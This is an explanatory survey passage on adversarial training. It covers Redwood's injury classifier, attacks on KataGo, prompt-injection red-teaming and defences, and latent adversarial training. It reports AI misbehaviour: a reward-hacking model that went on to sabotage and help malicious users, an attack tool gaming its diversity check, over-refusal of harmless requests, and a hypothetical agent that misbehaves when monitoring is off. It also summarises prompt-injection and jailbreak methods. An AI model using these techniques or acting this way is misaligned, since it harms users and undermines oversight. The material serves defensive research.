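Adversarial training neither hurt nor measurably improved performance on ordinary text. The baseline missed only two injuries, mostly because of the strict threshold, and a test with so few misses can't show whether the true miss rate has fallen.

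The failures that remained seemed somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten examples for each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled. The worst example for the baseline made it clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied, through a scene in the afterlife, that a character's father had died. This is weak evidence because it comes from one rater and ten examples per classifier. Members of the research team who used the tool also found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

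### The later verdict

Daniel Ziegler, the project's lead author, was much more critical a few months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022, posted as dmz). The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious sentence, but the project "fell well short of that target". Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate. Ziegler also regretted the tone of the team's first announcement, which had made the project seem more successful than it was.

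After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool to construct an example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the example a 0.10% probability of being injurious, well under the threshold.

The classifier had also learned surprisingly little from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although contractors had judged about two thirds of them injurious. Training could still have made attacks take longer because the filter's threshold was so low. If training raises an example's score from 0.1% to 1%, the filter will reject it, even though the classifier still rates it almost certainly harmless.

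Ziegler attributed the disappointing result partly to the examples. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so the contractors wrote borderline cases. A typical one included a remark implying that somebody had slit a throat the day before. The classifier had hardly any blatant failures to learn from, so it's unsurprising that some remained after training. Ziegler suggested rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures instead.

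The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were attacking it with the tool, so a contractor who found a trick could use it repeatedly. Retraining after each small batch of examples would have made old tricks useless and forced contractors to look for new ones.

The choice of task caused another problem, because a small classifier can miss an injury simply by not understanding the sentence, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but we would learn little from that about how to train a model that understands what it shouldn't do and does it anyway. Ziegler proposed training the story writer itself and counting only vividly described injuries. A model would then almost never fail unless it could describe an injury vividly, and a model with that ability should also be able to learn not to describe one.

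A discussion below the retrospective shows how easy it is to misjudge a fix. Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes as an injury when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because the example had been built to fool a different model, and that the relevant question was how easily someone using the same tools could find a failure in GPT-3.

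Ziegler did not regard the project as a clean negative result, since poor choices in the training process could explain the outcome. On this view, the project is evidence that robustness is hard for a team that makes many mistakes to achieve, but we can learn little from it about a better-run attempt at a more suitable task. That is reasonable, but the team proposed its explanations after the fact and didn't test them on the injury task. Testing them would have meant more or less starting again, and the team moved to simpler tasks that a program could check.

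### Learning to recognise the attack

Ziegler also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning signs of the attacks. Examples from an adversary can share features unrelated to the failure, such as the odd phrasing that a tool may leave behind when it swaps words one at a time. In the training data, 62% of tool-assisted rewrites were injurious, compared with 10% of ordinary excerpts. A classifier could therefore improve its score by flagging oddly phrased text more often, without getting better at recognising injuries.

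This would be a shortcut, like telling stars from moons by their position, except that adversarial training would have introduced it. Testing the classifier with the same kind of attack can't expose the shortcut, because the new examples have the same odd phrasing. The classifier would still miss an injury in a smoothly written story.

More rounds of training might solve the problem. Once the classifier rejects oddly phrased text, such text no longer counts as a successful attack, so the adversary has to describe injuries in text that reads like ordinary fiction. Only a classifier that recognises the injury can then reject these examples without also rejecting ordinary stories. But this works only if the adversary can still find such examples. If it can't, training stops, even though the classifier may have learned only what the attacks looked like. Ziegler expected this difficulty to persist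 until AI systems are powerful enough to transform society.

The evidence for the suspicion is indirect. Classifiers trained only on handwritten examples and paraphrases were also harder to break with the tool, even though neither set of examples was made with it, so some protection carried over from one style of attack to another. The classifiers may have become better at recognising injuries, or they may have learned habits that appear in contractors' writing with or without the tool.

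### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go avoids several of the injury project's problems. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge borderline cases, and an adversary can only place stones or pass. KataGo, an open-source Go program developed by David Wu, also has plenty of general skill. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Visits measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

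In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. With KataGo's search switched off, this worked in 99.9% of games. The researchers then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when no further move could change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program. This removed every failure of that kind, but it took a hand-written rule, which was possible because someone could state exactly when passing is safe.

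When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, they found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers considered much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

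The adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play, so it must be beating KataGo through a specific weakness rather than general skill. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the same weakness from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

### Attempts to defend it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play training games to start from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to a comment quoted in *Go has been un-solved*, the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months and were still improving. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits. But after Wang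 and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

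They also tested whether the type of network caused the failures. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. It might have learned a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, which could fail on a large ring. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players.

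The table gives the adversaries' win rates. "Retrained" means researchers trained an existing ring adversary further against the network shown or a similar one.

| Network | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
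| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
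| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a FAR.AI summary of the project. Rows with different visit counts can't be compared directly, because more search makes KataGo harder to beat.

Every defended network could still lose to some form of the ring attack, and the attacks usually took much less computing power than the defences. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the nine-round network. But the defences helped. The nine-round network lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary stopped making progress at higher visits, where the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

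Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring, which they named the gift attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, noted that similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games, where the rule almost never matters. The network's output in these positions didn't change when he switched to a different version of the rule. It had apparently learned that the shape is harmless, without accounting for the rare exception.

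### Why training on one ring doesn't cover the others

The different ring attacks look much the same to a person. The rings vary in size and location, and the stones inside them vary too, but the defence hardly changes. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the defended networks' internal representations did not generalise well from one variant to the next.

KataGo's developer suggested that rings vary too much for the network to learn to handle them from the few it meets in self-play. A ring may be large or small and linked tightly or loosely, the group inside may be safe or doomed, and other groups nearby may be racing to capture it. The number of combinations grows exponentially. Normal fights between groups are just as varied, but KataGo meets enough of them in self-play to handle them well, and too little of what it learns from them applies to rings. Each adversary exploits the one or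 two weaknesses it happens to find first, much as the searches over text settled on one kind of failure.

Adversarial training seems to have taught KataGo more than how to recognise the shape that one adversary used most. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. In the original network, the activity of a few parts of one layer differed clearly between the two positions. Adversarial training changed the activity of these parts in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that training changed the part of the network involved in the mistake, although a comparison of two positions can't show how general the correction was.

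### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has become much stronger in normal play since these tests. Its training log lists strong new networks in March and April 2026. In summer 2026 the project released a transformer-based network that, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, analyses games much more accurately at about the same speed. Neither page reports a test against the ring attack, and there seems to be no published test of the 2026 networks against a newly trained adversary.

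Greater strength alone is weak evidence that KataGo no longer has the problem, because the 2022 version was already far stronger than the adversary that beat it. The change of network type is not much better evidence, because the earlier vision transformer lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. However, Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, and KataGo's networks have had two more years of training since May 2024. Only a new attack on the current networks could show whether the problem remains.

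### What the two attempts imply for a third

In both projects, training protected the model well against attacks it had already seen, but a new search then found failures of the same kind. The Go results also help assess Ziegler's three explanations for the injury classifier's failure. The Go adversaries won whole games, so their successes were not borderline. Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence nine times, whereas Redwood had updated its classifier once during the final attack. KataGo was also highly capable at its task. Correcting those three faults might therefore not have been enough for the injury classifier.

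The Go experiments don't test Ziegler's remaining proposal, a task where failure requires skill. KataGo loses the ring because it evaluates the position wrongly, which is also a benign failure. A model that can recognise the forbidden behaviour might learn to avoid every form of it more easily than KataGo could learn to evaluate every possible ring, but neither project provides evidence either way.

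Ziegler believed that if Redwood had succeeded, it would have been the first to demonstrate a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. No later project appears to have published such a demonstration. The certificates for image classifiers don't demonstrate this, because they cover only small, precisely defined changes to particular images.

Tseng and colleagues still think that adversarial training could work in Go if the collection of attacks were large enough, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. The main obstacle is finding new attacks. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest developing attack methods that need less computing power, training against a varied population of players instead of a single opponent,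 or letting the defended program keep learning while an adversary tries to exploit it.

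## Does training on the failures found protect against those not found?

KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, then lost to new ones. Training may still protect a model against some undiscovered failures, depending on how closely they resemble the known ones.

In a prompt injection, an adversary hides an instruction in an email, web page or other text, hoping that an AI agent will obey it as if the user had written it. Suppose developers train an agent that reads a user's email to ignore emails that pose as messages from an administrator. They can then test it on new emails with the same pretence, on emails that use a different trick, or on ordinary emails from a company whose mail the agent has never handled. Good results on one of these tests are weak evidence of how the agent will do on the other two.

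### New examples of the same attack

The largest published experiment of this kind is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model as an adversary, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's main models. In each exercise, another model works on a task such as searching the web or writing code, and the adversary may alter one thing that model will read. The adversary can try out drafts of the change on the model and revise them. It earns a reward if its final version makes the model do something harmful, such as sending private data to an outsider. The other model earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

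OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack imitates the target model's reasoning so that the model mistakes the planted text for its own thoughts. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the project, reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's attempts to override a developer's instructions through the user's message succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

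The 0.05% comes from tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, but the adversary was the same. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, not against GPT-5.6. In Go, the defended KataGo also beat the original ring adversary, but lost many games once researchers had trained that adversary further. Still, GPT-Red can adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during an attempt, so OpenAI's test was harder than replaying old attacks.

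### New kinds of attack

Wallace and colleagues also kept some harder material out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some protection therefore extended to software writing, which was entirely missing from the attack training, but many attacks still succeeded, though scoring errors account for some of the apparent failures.

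These tests change the task or the strength of the attack more than they change the adversary. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection people wrote for a 2025 contest, but those attacks were written before the model existed. When OpenAI's automated search found a new class of prompt injections against its browser agent Atlas, the company trained a new model and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. The earlier training had evidently not covered that class well enough.

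Early success against unfamiliar attacks can also be misleading. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes SecAlign, a defence trained on two simple types of injection. Its designers reported that it resisted stronger attacks absent from its training, but attacks adapted to the defence later broke its successor.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

A November 2026 study from KTH in Stockholm and the universities of Waterloo and Zhejiang suggests that collecting more successful attacks can fail to give developers broad protection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results.

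The researchers ran two published attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The last two rows give the result for the attack that was most successful against each copy.

| Measure | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
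| Practice tasks in which an attack succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard test tasks hijacked after retraining | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| As a percentage | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The tool that looked much better as an adversary produced the worse training set. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools include a check meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that it passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a few techniques.

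The sample is small. If we treat the two results as independent, a gap as large as 19 against 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if both copies were equally vulnerable. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, so chance is a less likely explanation. The 40 tasks were unusually hard, because the researchers had chosen ones in which simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model. The two collections also differed in more than size, and by the researchers' measure both added little new coverage after an early point. The experiment therefore shows that a larger collection can protect less, but it doesn't isolate variety as the reason.

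An earlier paper from the same three institutions comes closer to isolating it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first added attacks generated by RL-Hammer to an existing training set. The average attack success rate over five held-out families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the generated attacks had clustered on two templates, both of which were among those five families. Against one unseen family, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

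The researchers then gave the adversary an extra reward for using a new technique. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and a program checks how well a list of known techniques explains the description. It scores the explanation from 1 to 5, and the extra reward is

r = 1 − (score − 1)/4

An attack earns no extra reward if known techniques fully explain it (a score of 5), however unusual its wording, and the full extra point if they don't explain it at all (a score of 1). The program updates the list of known techniques every 50 training steps, so a technique that was new in one period earns less in later ones.

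To test this reward, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the target model on the attacks from each period, then tested each copy against an unseen family of attacks. Without the reward, the unseen attacks' success rate rose from 20% in the first period to 25% in the fifth. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. These trends support the theory, but the two runs started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart. A comparison of complete training sets gave a clearer result. A model trained only on fixed attack templates failed against 26.0% of held-out template attacks and 50% of attacks from an adaptive search. A model trained on the varied set failed against 4.2% and 17.5%, respectively.

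PIPETTE, the remedy in the November study, combines a similar reward with training the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. The agent can rely on the request because an adversary can't change it, however often it rewords an injection. Standard injection attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Adversaries that rewrote their attacks about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

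### Why adversaries run out of variety

Adversaries rewarded only for success often seem to repeat similar attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three training runs in which the adversary's attacks kept succeeding while the average distance in meaning between them fell by 35% to 40%. All three runs used the same set of target behaviours, so they may not represent other cases. In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary experiments, an adversary trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many models with different weaknesses helped, because no single trick worked on all of them.

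One adversary can be more successful than another without being more repetitive. Among the trained adversaries in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the more successful ones tended to produce more varied successful attacks, although an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained adversaries. These comparisons measure how similar the texts are, and two texts with very different meanings can still rely on the same technique.

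### The prompts missing from the training set

Even a perfect adversary can leave gaps if it starts from too few prompts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, compare two quantities:

training risk = average over the training prompts of [ max over δ of L(x + δ) ]

population risk = average over all prompts people might write of [ max over δ of L(x + δ) ]

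Adversarial training lowers the training risk, but users encounter the population risk. Suppose that every training prompt is a harmful request in present-tense English, and that the model now refuses all of them with a worst-case loss of 0. If 10% of real harmful requests take another form, and the model complies with each at a loss of 1, the population risk is 0.1. A stronger search around the training prompts won't find these failures. Models have resisted elaborate attack strings but complied when someone translated a request into another language or put it in the past tense.

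The researchers' remedy, distributional adversarial training, starts with harmful replies and generates prompts that could have produced them. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, whereas most language models write from left to right. It generated 1,000 possible prompts for each reply, and the researchers kept the 16 most effective against the target model, for a total of 1,600 prompts.

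They then attacked each prompt as PGD attacks an image. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the adversary can shift these numbers gradually even though the result no longer corresponds to any real text. The adversary looks for the shift that most increases

log p(harmful reply) − log p(refusal)

and training changes the model to reduce this quantity. A separate term penalises changes in the model's replies to ordinary conversations.

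If no loss exceeds M and the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts is at most ε, the risk measured on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the population risk. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of prompts. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. The theorem shows why a better generator should help, but it guarantees nothing about a particular model because nobody knows ε for real language.

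The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one attack worked, including repeating the original request. XSTest measures whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Training | Optimised string | Random changes | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Answers on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
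| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Shifted embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Shifted embeddings and optimised strings | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Diffusion prompts with shifted embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training on shifted embeddings alone gave strong protection against optimised strings and random changes, although the training included neither. Protection can therefore carry over to a new kind of attack, but in this case it barely extended to the natural-sounding prompts from the diffusion model.

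The full method cut the rate at which any attack succeeded to 36%, mainly by reducing failures on diffusion prompts to 32%. The comparison on those prompts favours the new method, because the same technique generated both its training prompts and the attack. The harmful requests came from a different collection, so the result shows that protection extends to new examples of a familiar attack, but it doesn't show whether protection extends to natural prompts from other sources. The model trained on diffusion prompts alone still failed on 88% of requests with random changes.

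Training on more prompts helped when the prompts were effective. The success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22% as the number of training prompts per harmful reply rose from 1 to 16. But when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts for each reply, the rate was 61%, worse than with a single effective prompt.

### Refusals that last only a few words

Even with a better set of prompts, the model may learn little more than how to begin the standard refusal that developers usually train it to give. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested this on a Qwen model that had gone through distributional adversarial training. They forced the model to begin its reply with the first few tokens of a compliant answer and let it continue. It then refused much less often, and instead either kept complying or produced broken text.

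Training on a standard refusal teaches a model what to write after "I'm sorry", but not what to write once it has begun to comply. The researchers prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model can learn its behaviour after each opening separately. Real networks share parameters across openings, so they may recover without being trained to, but the training objective doesn't require it.

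Adversarial self-distillation instead trains the model on its own replies. One round goes as follows:

1. An adversary turns a harmful request into an attack on the current model.
2. The model under attack, called the student, writes a reply. If a judge finds the reply harmful, the program uses it for training.
3. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the original request without the attack, sometimes with an added instruction to refuse.
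4. At every position in the student's reply, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The comparison uses a measure called reverse KL divergence:

D = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Suppose that after a compliant opening there are only two ways to continue. The student carries on helping with probability 0.9 and turns back with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Then D is about 1.15. If the student moves to 0.5 and 0.5, D falls to 0.22, and it reaches zero when the two agree. The student thus gets a correction at the point where its reply is going wrong.

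Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the method on two models, and attacks on both succeeded less often than after distributional adversarial training. The Qwen model also switched to refusing more often after compliant openings of every length they tried. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only slightly. The method depends on the teacher recognising the original request as harmful, and the researchers left out requests that the teacher complied with. The method can therefore extend refusals to attacked versions of a request only if the model already refuses the original.

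### Training in one setting and use in another

A model may also behave well in the kind of situation used for training and badly elsewhere. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. It learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. The researchers then gave it safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still behaved badly when working as an agent, so anyone who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

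Safety training on a more diverse set of situations was effective. No adversary chose the situations, so this wasn't strictly adversarial training, but an adversary that searches only chats would leave the same gap.

Training against one failure can even make a related one more likely. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2026 finding by Anthropic about injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model reads. Training a model to recognise injections in tool results, the text an agent receives from a program or website, made early versions more likely to obey injections in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. The model may have learned to associate injections with tool results, and so to trust the user's message more, including any text pasted into it.

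### Ordinary data from elsewhere

The tests so far have all involved an adversary or a model with a known fault. Researchers have also hoped that training on adversarial examples would improve performance on ordinary data by making a model rely less on shortcuts.

In 2021 Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues tested this in a large question-answering experiment. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions either in the usual way or while trying to fool a model that answered in real time, so differences between the two sets of questions should come from the collection method and not from the workers. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a varied collection of datasets from other sources.

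One round of attack may be too few. In 2022 Eric Wallace, Adina Williams, Robin Jia and Douwe Kiela ran 20 rounds on the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. They updated the model after each round, so workers had to find new ways to fool it. Models trained on the resulting examples made 26% fewer errors on a test set written by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied in vocabulary and grammar. But all 20 rounds used a small set of paragraphs, so the results show that repeated attack can cover a narrow area well, but are weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

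After three rounds of adversarial training, Redwood's injury classifier missed as many injuries in ordinary stories as before. More recent studies of language models mostly test whether adversarial training harms general skill, and the harm is often small. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Llama scored 63.8% on a broad test of knowledge before distributional adversarial training and 63.9% after. On one science test, however, the larger Qwen model's score fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

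### Do larger models and more training help?

Larger models seem to learn more from each adversarial example. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI tested several families of language models that classified text. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training, but when trained this way they needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, and protection against one attack carried over better to similar ones. They still needed more computation overall, because a larger model uses more computation on each example.

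In the same study, attack success rose smoothly as adversaries used more computation. For every model studied, extra computation helped the attacks more than it helped adversarial training, though the trends left open the possibility that defenders would eventually gain the advantage with much larger models.

On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injections, the company says that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. But robustness still depends heavily on how long an adversary can keep trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the adversary could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. Robustness figures therefore can't be compared unless the adversary's budget is given for each.

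### Refusing harmless requests

A model can become harder to attack by refusing more of everything. Each method that trained on shifted embeddings reduced the share of XSTest questions Llama answered from 66% to about 46%. Qwen's share fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with the full method. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that their method leaves some excess refusal. The models probably learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous because this lowers the loss on attacked prompts almost as much as working out which requests are harmful. The penalty for changing replies to ordinary conversations may not prevent this, because few ordinary conversations sound dangerous.

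Developers can adjust the balance between helpfulness and robustness. With settings that kept Llama's answers on XSTest close to the original level, distributional adversarial training was about as robust to diffusion prompts as earlier methods, which had failed on 77% or more of requests. Keeping the model helpful therefore meant losing most of the new protection.

Prompt injection allows a better training signal because the user's own request is legitimate, so a refusal counts as a failure. Developers can reward the agent only when it both ignores the injection and finishes the task. In He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of tasks before training when it was not under attack. This fell to 49.5% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks with fixed demonstrations, but only to 60.8% with their full method, which rewarded finishing the task. With PIPETTE, the figure rose slightly,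 from 61.86% to 64.95%. OpenAI likewise reports that, in its own tests, GPT-5.6's training did not reduce its general ability or make it refuse legitimate requests.

Even with the better signal, He et al. found that their agent was sometimes too cautious, treating all outside data as unsafe, including data it needed for the task. Such an agent, asked to pay an invoice, might ignore a planted instruction to send money elsewhere but also refuse to use the amount printed on the invoice. The agent also made the opposite mistake, correctly describing an instruction as untrustworthy and then carrying it out. The rewards for ignoring the injection and for finishing the task depended only on the task's final outcome. A judge also scored the agent's reasoning at each step, but no reward depended directly on whether each action followed from that reasoning.

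## Does it help to attack the network's internal activity instead of its input?

Most of the adversaries described so far had to produce the image, maze or prompt on which the target model failed. That may be impossible for some failures, for instance if a model misbehaves only after reading the solution to a puzzle that nobody can yet solve. Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a kind of input without producing an example, or change the network's internal activity directly.

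### Describing a situation instead of producing it

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), the AI researcher Evan Hubinger develops a proposal by Paul Christiano. Christiano wanted models that never behave unacceptably, which is a narrower aim than always performing well. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing interesting is acceptable, but deceiving the developers might not be. The standard has to be strict enough that developers can be satisfied with a model that always meets it and earns a high average reward, but lenient enough that meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder.

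Some inputs that lead to unacceptable behaviour involve future events that nobody can predict in detail, so an adversary may be unable to construct them. Christiano therefore suggested letting the adversary propose a pseudo-input, a description of a class of inputs, such as "a news report about next year's election". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description.

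The descriptions have to be general enough that the adversary can easily find one on which the model behaves badly, if there is one, but not so general that no model could pass. For example, "an input that contains X" is fair, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" isn't, because it already includes the failure that the test is supposed to reveal.

### Hubinger's penalty

It is hard to draw this line by a fixed rule, so Hubinger used probabilities instead. The penalty for a description is

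P(an input in deployment fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits)

The adversary looks for the description with the highest penalty, and training changes the model to reduce it. Suppose that the model is an agent that manages a company's files, and that the adversary is considering two situations:

| Situation | Share of deployment inputs | Unacceptable behaviour when it occurs | Penalty |
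|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks the agent to delete old files | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0002 |
| A message reports that monitoring is off | 0.001% | 90% | 0.000009 |

The adversary chooses the first situation because its penalty is about 22 times as high, even though the agent nearly always misbehaves in the second. Once training reduces the failure rate in the first situation below 0.0045%, the second has the higher penalty.

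The penalty is the probability that a deployment input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour. It therefore can't exceed the model's total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that total if the description covers every bad input. The adversary could always reach the total by describing "any input on which the model behaves unacceptably", but then the overseer who estimates the probabilities would have to find the failures without the adversary's help.

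The formula treats all unacceptable behaviour as equally bad. Hubinger notes that developers could use expected harm instead. If misbehaviour with monitoring off does 100 times as much harm, the second situation scores 0.0009 and the adversary chooses it first.

The overseer might be a person who can consult the model being trained. A bad model could mislead such an overseer, so Hubinger suggested consulting an older version that developers already trust. The overseer should also start out uncertain, so that by default it gives a high penalty to a model it doesn't understand. This makes it hard for any model to pass, including a good one. The overseer can become confident in a good model only with tools that reveal a great deal about how the model works. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition and thought the approach had little chance without such tools.

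### Changing the numbers inside the network

Researchers have done more experiments on the other kind of relaxation, in which the adversary alters the network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network calculates on the way from input to output. In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), Adam Jermyn compares the altered activations to intrusive thoughts. The adversary can force a harmful thought on the model while the input is harmless, and training teaches the model not to act on that thought.

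Suppose a model has an activation h that is 1 if the prompt contains a secret password and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves whenever 2 × h − 1 is positive. The result is −1 for ordinary prompts and 1 for prompts with the password. An adversary that writes prompts would have to guess the password, but one that can raise h by 0.6 gets 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 on an ordinary prompt, so the model misbehaves. If training then reduces the weight on h from 2 to 0.9, a prompt with the password gives only −0.1, so the password no longer triggers the misbehaviour even though nobody has found it.

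The outcome depends on how far the adversary can change h. If training reduced the weight only to 1.5, the adversary could reach only 1.5 × 0.6 − 1 = −0.1, and the model would pass. But the password would still give 0.5, so the trigger would still work.

Latent adversarial training applies this idea to real networks, which have thousands of activations in every layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into the layers before the attack, f, and the layers after it, g. With θ for the network's parameters, the objective is

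min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], where the size of δ is at most ε

This is the min-max objective for images, except that the adversary adds its change δ to the activations f(x) instead of the input x. One round goes as follows:

1. The program runs an ordinary training example through f and records the activations at the chosen layer.
2. The adversary alters these activations by projected gradient descent, as it would alter pixels, and keeps the total change within ε. It also brings any activation outside the range found in the current batch of examples back to the edge of that range.
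3. The program runs the altered activations through g, and changes the network's parameters so that the output is closer to the correct one despite the attack.

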